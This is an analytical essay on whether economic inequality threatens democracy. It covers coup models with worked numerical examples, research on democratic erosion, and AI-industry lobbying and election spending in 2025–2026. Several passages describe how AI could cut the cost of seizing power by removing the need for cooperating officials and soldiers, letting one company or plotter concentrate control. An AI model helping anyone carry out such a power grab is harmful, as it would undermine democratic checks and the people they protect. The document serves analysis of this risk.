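Carles Boix (2015), in *Empirical Evidence*, a chapter of his book *Democracy and Redistribution*, says that conflict over redistribution depends on inequality and on how easily owners can move their wealth. When inequality is low, poorer voters demand less redistribution and the rich can accept the taxes. Owners also have less to fear if they can take their wealth elsewhere. Land can't be moved, so Boix expects the fiercest conflicts in highly unequal countries whose wealth is mostly land. AI is a mixed case because a model can be sent abroad in minutes but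 a data centre can't.

Acemoglu and Robinson model the choice in more detail in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000). Their model country has a rich elite and a poorer majority. In a democracy, the majority sets the tax rate and the government shares out the revenue equally. The more unequal the country, the higher the tax rate the majority wants. If everyone had the same wealth, the majority would want no redistribution, because nobody would gain from it.

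The elite can mount a coup to stop paying these taxes, but the turmoil destroys part of everyone's income while it lasts. The elite goes ahead if the taxes it expects to avoid, now and in later years, are worth more than the income it would lose. Coups are most tempting in a recession, when there is less income to lose.

The majority can try to prevent a coup by cutting taxes. But it can raise them again once the recession is over, so a promise not to do so isn't credible. If the elite would lose little enough from a coup, even a tax rate of zero today won't prevent one, because a coup would also spare the elite the taxes of later years. The model is meant to explain why some unequal countries keep switching between democracy and dictatorship. Argentina, for example, lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

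In this model, reducing inequality can provoke a coup. Land reform or better schooling makes a coup less attractive in the long run, because voters in a more equal country choose lower taxes. But an elite that expects a radical reform has a reason to stage a coup before it happens. Acemoglu and Robinson give the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

An example with invented numbers shows what AI might change. Ten households earn 1,000 between them. The government taxes all income at 30% and splits the 300 equally, so each household gets 30 back. The richest household can end the tax by subverting democracy through bribery or a coup.

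| | Richest household earns 20% of income | Richest household earns 50% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 200 | 500 |
| Tax paid | 60 | 150 |
| Money received back | 30 | 30 |
| Net loss from the tax | 30 | 120 |
| Result of subverting democracy at a cost of 60 | Loses 30 | Gains 60 |
| Result of subverting democracy at a cost of 20 | Gains 10 | Gains 100 |

When subverting democracy costs 60, the gain exceeds the cost only in the unequal country. If AI cuts the cost to 20, the gain exceeds it in both countries, so starting inequality no longer determines the outcome.

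A household with income *y* loses *t* × (*y* − *m*), where *t* is the tax rate and *m* is the average income. The household gains from subverting democracy when this loss is greater than the cost of doing so. With a 30% tax and a cost of 60, the richest household gains only if it earns more than 30% of all income. With a cost of 20, the threshold is about 17%.

Inequality would still affect how far voters would have to cut the tax to remove the household's incentive to subvert democracy. If subverting democracy costs 20, cutting the tax from 30% to 20% would be enough in the more equal country, but voters in the unequal country would have to cut it to 5%. In a perfectly equal country, the household would gain nothing from a coup, however cheap it became, because the tax would cost the household nothing.

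The calculation assumes that people subvert democracy only to save money, but some people want to rule. If the richest household valued power itself at 40, subverting democracy would be worth 70 to it in the more equal country, and it would go ahead even at the original cost of 60. The importance of inequality in these models therefore depends heavily on greed being the main motive.

AI could plausibly make seizing power easier, because much of the difficulty lies in needing other people. The LessWrong post on extreme power concentration lists what protects democracies from coups: a widely shared belief that the government is legitimate, many officials who can each block a decision, and professional norms among soldiers and civil servants. These protections work only if the plotter needs people to cooperate. Inequality can weaken them, for example if a bribe is worth many years of an official's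 salary or if soldiers see nothing in the system worth defending.

The argument that inequality makes it easier to seize power is strongest while doing so still takes many people. Once AI can do their work, a plotter has less need to bribe people or exploit their grievances, which inequality makes easier. Nobody has measured how hard it is to subvert a democracy today, let alone how hard it would be with advanced AI. It could even become harder for a while if AI helped auditors and journalists uncover plots.

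### Would rival elites prevent it?

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, but members of real elites compete with one another, and most would end up outside the small ruling group if power became concentrated. Billionaires who hate taxes may object even more to being ruled by another billionaire.

The number of rivals can differ a lot between countries with the same Gini coefficient. For example, two countries could each have ten households, a total income of 1,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.40. In the first, one household earns 500 and the other nine share the rest equally. In the second, five households earn 180 each and five earn 20 each. The 30% tax from the earlier example would cost the rich a total of 120 in either country.

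In the country with five rich households, though, each household loses only 24, so none would pay 60 to subvert democracy alone. They could split the bill at 12 each, but each would prefer the others to pay, and would have to trust whoever took charge not to rob the others afterwards. This rivalry and distrust protect democracy as long as subverting it costs more than any one household would lose. If AI cut the cost to 20, any of the five could go ahead without the others.

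Rich people also benefit from democracy. Ansell and Samuels argue that inequality need not damage it, mainly because democracy protects property from arbitrary rulers, economic elites often helped to design its institutions, and governments of every party depend on private investment and tend to avoid scaring investors away. They found no such damage in data on more than 100 countries. The Social Science Research Council's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* adds an argument from the economist Jess Benhabib and the political scientist Adam Przeworski. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has millions, so he may accept some redistribution rather than give up the freedom that comes with democracy.

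The earlier example leaves out the risk that the new ruler would confiscate his backers' income. Suppose the household that earns 500 thinks there is a 15% chance of this. That adds an expected loss of 75 to the cost of 60, for a total of 135, which is more than the 120 in tax it would save by giving up democracy. If AI cut the cost from 60 to 20, the total would fall to 95 and subversion would pay again. In the more equal country, the same fear would add 30, for a total of 50, which is still more than the 30 at stake. Subversion would then pay only in the less equal country, so inequality would decide the outcome after all. But this fear restrains only the new ruler's backers, and someone who expects to be that ruler can ignore it.

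Some historical evidence suggests that quarrels within elites deserve attention. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman attribute fewer than a third of the cases in which a democracy returned to authoritarian rule to conflicts between elites and masses over distribution. A model in which a united elite fights the poor over taxes may therefore fail to explain most of these cases. Rivalry within elites doesn't necessarily make democracies safer, though, since a quarrel between two factions can also end in a coup.

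Rivals are a more reliable check when they hold different kinds of power. The LessWrong post follows the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can convert one kind into another, as a businessman does when he funds a politician, but usually not easily. A senior official at the Federal Bureau of Investigation may have no way to become rich or famous. A company that could run propaganda, factories, weapons and government offices with the same AI would need to bargain much less with people who hold the other kinds of power.

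Rivals may also give in once one of them looks likely to win. Suppose a rich man who opposes a takeover keeps a fortune of 10 if it fails and 1 if it succeeds, while joining leaves him with 4 if it fails and 5 if it succeeds. If he thinks the takeover has a 50% chance of success, he can expect an average of 5.5 from opposing it and 4.5 from joining. At 70%, he can expect 3.7 from opposing it and 4.7 from joining, so he would join even though he would prefer that nobody had attempted it. Kurz sees similar behaviour in business, where potential rivals of a dominant company often prefer to cooperate with it.

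Only a few companies in AI are important enough for their refusal to matter. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer with political ambitions depends on some of these companies, any of which might be able to stop it by cutting off supplies. But a government or a plotter seeking their help would need to win over only a handful of executives.

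Rivalry among billionaires probably does more to prevent an open seizure of power than the slow weakening of checks on power. Billionaires who would fight over who should rule can still agree on lower taxes, weaker regulators and friendlier judges. Each change benefits all of them at the time. If one of them later tried to take over, the others would need the courts and regulators they had helped to weaken.

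## Do unequal democracies lose their checks on power more often?

Since the mid-1990s, elected leaders in about two dozen democracies have weakened the courts, harassed the press or undermined elections. Political scientists call this democratic erosion, and it has happened often enough for them to test whether it is more common in unequal countries. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, found that it is, and they count inequality among the strongest predictors of erosion. Several other researchers have found little or no effect of inequality on democracy. Researchers disagree partly about causes and partly about what counts as losing democracy.

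### How researchers identify erosion

Leaders usually erode democracy gradually and try to hide it, so its start is hard to date. Rau and Stokes follow a method by the political scientist Melis Laebens, who used expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that scores political institutions around the world. The method uses five indicators of horizontal accountability, which is control of the government by courts and legislatures, such as whether the government obeys the high courts and whether it purges judges. It uses another seven for vertical accountability, which is control by voters and civil society, including censorship, harassment of journalists and intimidation at elections.

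A country counts as eroding if at least one indicator of each kind has fallen significantly within the past five years. A country whose president bullied reporters but left the courts and the legislature alone would therefore not count. The threshold for "significantly" is 68% credibility, which is more lenient than the usual 95%. The country must not have been autocratic when voters first elected the leader. Laebens also examined each case and dropped those in which the decline did not come from a leader's attempt to gain power.

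This produced 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, averaging nine years each. The countries include Hungary, India, Turkey, Venezuela and the United States. Most remained democracies in the sense that voters could still remove the government. Rau and Stokes classify only Venezuela as having become an autocracy by the end of the period.

The SSRC essay gives South Africa and Brazil as examples of very unequal countries where democracy survives, yet both are among the 22 that eroded. Both can be true because a democracy can lose some of its checks on power and still hold elections that the government loses, as happened in Brazil in 2022.

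Some political scientists doubt that expert ratings reliably capture trends in democracy. This would be a serious problem here if experts judged leaders more harshly in unequal countries. The result at least held when Rau and Stokes used another list of countries with eroding democracies that leaves out India, the Philippines and Senegal, so it does not depend on those debatable cases.

### How large is the difference?

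The main analysis covers 92 countries and 1,922 country-years, where a country-year is one country in one year. About 9% of them were years of erosion. Rau and Stokes used a logit model, which converts a country's Gini coefficient into a probability between 0 and 1. The first step is to calculate a score *z* from the Gini coefficient *G*, measured after taxes and benefits on the scale of 0 to 100:

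*z* = −4.934 + 0.067 × *G*

The second step turns the score into the probability *p* that the country is eroding in a given year:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

| | Gini coefficient | Score *z* | Probability of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden in 2017 | 26.4 | −3.165 | 4.0% |
| Median Gini in the data | 34 | −2.656 | 6.6% |
| United States in 2017 | 38.4 | −2.361 | 8.6% |

Rau and Stokes report 8.4% for the United States, and the small difference comes from rounding in the published coefficients. They report 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in their data.

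Each additional Gini point raises the odds of erosion by about 7%. The standard error on the slope is 0.017, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%. The range is this wide partly because 1,922 country-years contain much less information than 1,922 separate countries would. If democracy in Turkey was eroding in 2015, for example, it was probably still eroding in 2016.

These percentages give the chance that erosion is under way in a given year. That is much higher than the chance that it begins in that year, because a typical period of erosion lasts nine years. Erosion began in only about 1.2% of country-years (23 of 1,922).

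Democracy eroded in Hungary and Poland, although incomes in both countries are more equal than in the median democracy. Such exceptions don't refute the model. It gives a probability of erosion of about 5% at a Gini coefficient of 30, so we would expect two out of 40 countries at that level to be eroding in a typical year. But the exceptions show that fairly equal incomes don't guarantee that checks on power will survive. Hungary is less unequal than South Africa or Brazil, yet its government took control of much of the media and the state universities and changed the electoral law in its own favour.

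### Fortunes, national wealth and the age of a democracy

The Gini coefficient barely reflects changes at the very top, so Rau and Stokes repeated the analysis with the shares of income and wealth that go to the top 1%, the top 10% and the bottom 50%. They ran 12 models, with and without controls for national income and the year. Erosion was more likely where the top groups had larger shares and less likely where the bottom half did. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level in 11 of the models, and the P-value in the other was 0.051. The wealth share of the top 1% was the best predictor by a small margin.

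Even the top 1% includes more than a million households in the United States. A country where one person owns $300 billion could have the same top share as a country where 3,000 people own $100 million each. We therefore can't learn from any of these models whether a handful of enormous fortunes is more dangerous than a broad upper class.

In the newer data, national income has a weaker and less consistent link to democratic erosion than inequality has. The SSRC essay describes earlier research which found that democracies survived indefinitely once income per person stayed above $6,055 in 1985 dollars. The newer data also show no sign that long-established democracies are safer, although they once seemed to be, even when the United States, the oldest democracy in the sample, is excluded. The quality of the civil service has no robust link to erosion either, but the measure is so coarse that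 this finding deserves little weight.

In a model that also includes inequality and national income, the odds of erosion rise by about 20% with each passing year. Rau and Stokes think this is because leaders learn from one another. For example, Hugo Chávez had Venezuela's constitution rewritten in 1999 to give himself more power, and the presidents of Ecuador and Bolivia later did something similar. This explanation is plausible, but a variable that counts the years will also reflect anything else that grew over the same period, such as social media use.

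A model based on inequality, national income and the year predicts democratic erosion fairly well. Given a random country-year with erosion and a random one without, it assigns the higher probability to the one with erosion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Polarization as a link

Inequality may erode checks on power by making supporters of different parties hate each other, which political scientists call affective polarization. It differs from disagreement about policy, since two people can want nearly the same tax rate and still despise each other's party.

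In their article for the AFT, Rau and Stokes explain how fear of the other party could protect a leader who attacks the courts. Suppose a voter values independent courts at 10 points and thinks a victory for the other party would do her 4 points of harm. She will vote against her own party's candidate if he threatens the courts. If she comes to expect 15 points of harm, she will vote for him anyway, although she values the courts as much as before. A leader who wants to escape the courts therefore has a reason to make his opponents seem as frightening as possible.

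The best evidence for the earlier part of this chain comes from inside the United States. Eldes, McCarty and colleagues (2026) found that income inequality within a state has a large causal effect on polarization in its legislature. As inequality rises, Republicans replace moderate Democrats, and the Democrats who remain are more liberal on average. The study measures how far apart legislators are on policy, which is only an indirect guide to hatred among voters.

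Rau and Stokes found that polarization strongly predicts democratic erosion, and that inequality still predicts it when they account for polarization. Given a random country-year with erosion and one without, a model using only polarization and the year ranks the one with erosion as more at risk 83% of the time. Adding the Gini coefficient raises this to 88%. They conclude that inequality also contributes to erosion in ways other than through polarization, for example by convincing people that their institutions are too corrupt to be worth defending.

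Polarization is hard to treat as a separate cause, though, because leaders who erode democracy also stir up polarization. Some of the polarization in the data may be a result of the erosion rather than a cause of it.

### Does inequality cause the erosion?

Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that the erosion of democracy causes inequality, rather than the reverse. If it did, one would expect inequality to rise under leaders who eroded democracy. But Rau and Stokes point out that incomes became more equal under two such leaders on the left, Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador. Even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India favoured more generous spending than rival right-wing parties.

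This is a reasonable argument about what happens after erosion begins, but the political causes of inequality can be much older. South Africa inherited its extreme inequality from governments that most of its people could not vote for. The same history may have left it with institutions that a later president found easy to abuse.

*Reinvestigating the Reciprocal Relationship between Democracy and Income Inequality* (Knutsen 2015) describes how democracy came before equality in Mauritius. The country was very unequal at independence, when plantation owners made up 1% to 2% of the population and received much of the national income. Elected governments then taxed progressively and expanded schooling and health care, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.50 in 1965 to 0.37 in 1987. Researchers often list Mauritius among the poor countries whose democracies lasted because incomes were fairly equal,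 a conclusion that someone could easily draw from the 1987 figure alone.

Country fixed effects help with this problem because they compare each country only with its own past. Rau and Stokes added them in an appendix, and inequality remained a significant predictor. This is probably their best evidence that lasting differences between countries don't explain the whole pattern. However, a logit model with country fixed effects drops countries where democracy never eroded, because their outcome never changes, so the result rests on at most 22 countries.

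It also leaves open whether something else changed at the same time as inequality. In *Reply to Fiscella*, Rau and Stokes (2025) answered a letter that had asked about their choice of period and their few variables. They chose the last 25 years because erosion became more common then, whereas earlier threats to democracy usually came from military coups. They had also tried corruption as a predictor and found no robust link.

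More importantly, according to the reply, inequality and the other structural factors are only part of the explanation. From the 1980s, established left-wing parties courted university-educated city dwellers and became less recognisably working-class, while conservative parties continued to oppose social spending. New nationalist parties could then win over voters whom neither side seemed to represent. In an essay for the FES, a German political foundation, Stokes adds that these voters no longer believed the promise that globalisation would make everyone better off.

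Globalisation might therefore have both raised inequality and created the grievances that nationalist leaders exploited. If so, taxing the rich might do little to prevent democratic erosion unless the money helped the voters who had lost out.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Research from before the recent wave of democratic erosion is divided. In *Inequality and Democracy*, Houle (2009) found that inequality makes existing democracies less secure but has no net effect on whether dictatorships become democratic. Knutsen retested this with data from about 120 countries, from the 1960s to the late 2000s.

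His main measure of equality was the share of manufacturing income that goes to wages. A higher wage share usually means less inequality, because most people live from wages while the rich also earn from capital. At first the data seemed to support the usual view. Even with fixed effects for countries and years, a rise in the wage share from 20% to 60% went with a democracy score about 9.5 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale.

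Knutsen then allowed for the possibility that democracy affects inequality. He used the generalised method of moments, which here uses a country's earlier inequality to predict its later inequality. The predicted part can't be a response to political events that happened after the earlier inequality. If it is still associated with less democracy, the case that inequality is the cause is stronger.

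Most of the link between inequality and democracy disappeared. In one set of ten models with yearly data, a higher wage share went with more democracy in six and less in four. Only one of the ten results was statistically significant, and that model failed a diagnostic test. Results using the Gini coefficient were no stronger. Knutsen could reproduce Houle's result on the survival of democracies only by including year effects, which roughly halved the sample, and could not reproduce it with Gini coefficients.

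This is good evidence that the simple correlation overstates what we know, but weaker evidence that inequality has no effect. Inequality changes so slowly that its past values help little in predicting its changes, which makes the estimates imprecise. In one of Knutsen's main models, a 10-point rise in the wage share goes with a 1.4-point increase in the democracy score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.4 to 4.1, which fits either no effect or a fairly substantial one.

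His data also include dictatorships, and they come mostly from a time when democracies were more likely to fall to soldiers than to elected presidents. Rau and Stokes leave out democracies that fell to coups. In the AFT article, they accept that inequality did not very reliably predict which democracies were vulnerable in the twentieth century. Both results can be right if inequality does little to cause coups but helps people like Chávez and Orbán win elections or stay popular. The same difference may explain why Ansell and Samuels, whose data begin in 1960, found no damage to democracy from inequality.

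*Does inequality undermine democracy?*, a post on the blog Stats and Society, argues that Rau and Stokes control for too little and that their evidence is purely correlational. This is partly unfair because the post does not mention their test with country fixed effects, but that test does not solve the problem.

The author also ran new regressions using the income shares of the top 1% and top 0.1%, and the wealth share of the top 1%. Countries with higher top income shares tended to be less democratic, but wealth shares had no significant association with democracy. Within countries, the results were mixed, and the significant associations were tiny. There was some sign that inequality harmed democracy once the top 1% received more than 15% or 20% of all income, but it disappeared when the author used earlier values of inequality to guard against reverse causation.

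These results are informal and have not been peer reviewed. They also use overall democracy scores, which can hide the erosion Rau and Stokes are looking for. If 5 countries out of 100 lose 20 points each and the others stay the same, the average score falls by only 1 point, even though those 5 countries have declined seriously. But a yes-or-no measure of erosion ignores declines too small to cross its threshold and treats all larger ones alike.

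Krauss argues in *The scientific limits of understanding the (potential) relationship between complex social phenomena* that researchers are much more limited in how they can study the relationship between democracy and inequality than they usually admit. The disagreements above support this, because small choices about the measure, period and method are enough to make the effect appear or vanish.

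### Is wealth a better place to look?

If inequality weakens democracy because rich people can buy influence, wealth inequality should do more harm than income inequality. *Democracy in Unequal Times* (Jia, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Nottingham, compared the two in 140 countries between 1970 and 2020. Income inequality had no significant effect on the quality of democracy, but a larger wealth share for the top 1% reduced it, mainly in countries that were already democracies. In the models, a country's democracy score depends partly on its score five years earlier, so the harm can build up. As an invented example, a permanent rise in wealth inequality might lower the score by 1 point in the first five-year period, with 80% of any change carrying over to the next period. The total loss would then be 1.8 points after the second period and would eventually approach 5.

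The finding is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Rau and Stokes found that income and wealth inequality both predict democratic erosion, and the Stats and Society post found even less evidence of a link for wealth than for income. Data on wealth are also worse than data on income. Some countries estimate wealth from taxes on living people and others from taxes on inheritances, so researchers have to make many assumptions to compare countries.

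Jia also reports a result by the economists Bagchi and Fagerstrom that may help explain the disagreement. They found that wealth inequality harms democracy when the fortunes come from political connections, but found no such harm from overall or inherited wealth inequality. An oligarch who got rich from government contracts has a reason and an opportunity to keep a friendly leader in office. If this is right, studies that use top wealth shares will get inconsistent results, because those shares don't distinguish his fortune from one made by inventing a popular product.

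Comparing American states avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, since the states share a constitution and a federal government. Schechtl (2025) combined new estimates of wealth inequality in the 50 states with the State Democracy Index, which Grumbach (2022) built from 51 indicators of electoral democracy in *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*. Schechtl found that democratic performance declined in states where wealth inequality rose, even after controlling for lasting differences between states and changes that affected all states in the same year. The wealth shares of the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% had the strongest links to the decline.

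He measured changes in inequality rather than its level. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), he noted that New York is one of the most unequal states in wealth but does not score badly on democracy. One untested explanation is that an unequal state may have had decades to build institutions that cope with its rich residents, while a state where inequality rises suddenly may be unprepared.

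Party politics complicates the result. Where wealth inequality was rising, growing Republican strength in the legislature was associated with democratic decline, and Grumbach identifies Republican control as the strongest predictor of decline. Party control could be a rival explanation, or it might be a step between inequality and decline, since Eldes and colleagues found that income inequality itself increases the share of seats Republicans hold. Either way, the finding may reflect American party politics in this period more than a general relationship between wealth and democracy.

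The correlation between inequality and democratic erosion since 1995 is robust, but researchers still dispute whether inequality causes erosion. A modest effect seems more likely than none, because the pattern also appears within countries and American states, and because there is separate evidence that inequality increases polarization. To settle the question, researchers would need a case in which inequality changed for reasons unrelated to politics, and such cases are rare.

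### From elected leaders to AI companies

All of this evidence is about governments. None of the 12 indicators used to identify eroding countries measures private power. A government could become completely dependent on one company's AI, and the country would still not count as eroding unless its leader attacked the courts and the press or interfered with elections.

The mechanisms also differ, because polarization and resentment help someone who needs votes, while the head of an AI company can gain power without being popular. Many leaders who erode democracy lose office because they become unpopular. The AFT article describes how Polish voters took away the ruling party's majority in 2023 and how South Africa's governing party forced out President Jacob Zuma in 2018, when he seemed likely to lead it to defeat. Voters cannot remove a company's founder this way and can only elect a government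 that is willing and able to regulate the company.

The evidence applies most directly to a president who uses AI to watch the opposition or to replace disloyal officials. He has to win an election first, and inequality may make that easier. The evidence also applies indirectly to AI companies, because a leader who packs the courts and frightens the press removes some of the institutions that could restrain such a company. He might also offer the company protection from regulators in return for its help.

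It is much less clear that the effect would stay the same size. If the whole correlation is causal and the United States reduced its Gini coefficient by 3 points, from 38.4 to 35.4, its probability of erosion would fall from 8.6% to 7.2%. That estimate assumes that leaders who try to erode democracy have the same tools as leaders had between 1995 and 2020. In the United States in 2020 and in Brazil in 2022, presidents who had lost elections tried to stay in power, and courts that were still independent ruled against them. If AI let a president ignore such rulings, a country with a low Gini coefficient could be in more danger than its history suggests.

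## Does concentrated wealth shape the laws made for AI?

A country can keep independent courts and fair elections and still fail to control AI companies if its legislators write laws to suit the richest people. Political scientists have long argued about how often American legislators do this. Since 2025, AI companies and their investors have spent enough on politics to provide a new test case.

### Whose preferences become law?

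In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared what Americans wanted with what their government did. Their database covered 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. For each issue, they estimated how strongly middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile supported a policy change. They recorded where the main interest groups stood and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

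A statistical model that included all the groups estimated the influence of each while holding the views of the others constant. Well-off people and business groups had substantial influence, and middle-income Americans had almost none. They still often got what they wanted, but mostly when richer people wanted it too.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* to count how often the rich and the middle class got their way. A summary from the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes limits on political spending, reports that the two groups agreed on roughly 90% of issues. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time, or in roughly 94 of 178 cases. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so we can't rule out an even split.

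The two results can come from the same data because the methods use different sets of issues. The count uses only issues on which the majorities of the two groups were on opposite sides. The model also uses issues on which both groups favoured a change but one was keener, and it has trouble separating groups with such similar views. The count's weakness is that it treats a huge tax cut and a minor rule change as one win each. Winning half the time is also a good result for a group as small as people with high incomes, because they would lose most of their disagreements with the much larger middle if everyone's views counted equally.

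In *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), Lax, Phillips and Zelizer studied 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015. They considered senators' party loyalties alongside the wishes of the rich, and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the rich.

Neither side of this debate measured the influence of billionaires. Someone at the 90th percentile is more likely to be a dentist than an investor in AI companies, and may well want those companies regulated. The findings on business groups are probably a better guide to AI policy than those on rich individuals.

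The conditions argument also depends on the rich gaining influence as inequality rises, which none of these studies tested. In *Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, York (2017) claims that there is no evidence of this. Because so few people have looked, the lack of evidence only weakly supports his view, but it does mean that Gilens and Page's result can't settle whether the rich gain influence as inequality rises.

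### What the companies spend on lobbying

More than 500 organisations lobbied the American government about AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in the same period of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double what it had spent a year earlier, and that Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple.

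Lobbying spending rose again between July and September. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the title is a watchdog group's total. The companies use different accounting methods, so their figures can't be compared exactly. Nvidia had spent only $640,000 in all of 2024. Older technology companies have lobbied on this scale for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

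These are small sums for such companies. Nvidia spent about $1 on lobbying in the quarter for every $2.8 million of its market value, and thousands of less valuable companies could have afforded the same. Access to officials may matter more than the amount spent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with President Trump. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes that decision and the later push by both parties in Congress for stricter controls.

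Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense doesn't show that any decision changed, or even which side of a bill a company was on. Anthropic, which funds a campaign for stricter rules, spent more in these nine months than OpenAI. Neither company's lobbying kept the government from intervening. In June 2026, the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, as PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports.

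### The 2026 elections

Much more money went into elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political action committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Two networks of super PACs took opposing sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First followed a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards.

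| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the race of Alex Bores | More than $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

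The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, which may be partly because it covers only races for Congress.

Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates who were going to win anyway, so its higher success rate does not show that its money worked better. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can distort a record. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, by the morning after the election, crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races in which they had taken a side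 and there was a result.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him and he lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's spending may have helped keep Bores out of Congress without gaining the industry a friendlier vote.

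The attack may have been aimed at other legislators as much as at Bores. A politician who sees a network spend $8 million against someone who regulated AI might decide to work on another subject. This influence is very hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write, and success rates don't capture it.

If the aim was to frighten people, it also had drawbacks. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the primary that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. The network then became cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

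One of the exceptions was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, though Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. We can't tell how much the AI industry's support hurt her, because Republicans lost all over the country and Democrats took both houses of Congress. But the industry had become unpopular. Two-thirds of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

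Even candidates who win don't always do what their funders want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later favoured state regulation of AI. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money.

Concentrated wealth may still be politically harmful. An election in which voters care about AI is about the hardest place for AI money to succeed. The same money might have more influence in a year when voters pay less attention to AI, or on a technical rule that few of them have heard of.

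### Can Congress stop the states?

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so the states have written their own. They enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. The industry has therefore wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state laws.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Quinlan reported a second attempt that November (*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

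President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, but an executive order can't repeal a state's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override state AI laws over the following year was a statute.

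The bill that came closest to the industry's aim began in June 2026 as a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft proposed to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo independent audits or report incidents.

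In November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published a different plan, under which federal law would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, a state could still require one every year, which the July version would not have allowed. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan had not released the full text.

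The ban, the industry's main request, became weaker in each version, going from ten years to three and then to a rule that would leave the strictest states alone. Companies lobbied for the ban, while state legislators and groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) lobbied against it. The timing suggests that the election changed the bill more than lobbying by either side did.

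The structure of Congress also worked against the industry here. A bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto, so rich opponents can often block one they dislike. This protects companies from new federal rules, but it also makes it harder for them to get Congress to pass a law that stops states from regulating AI.

### Colorado and Connecticut

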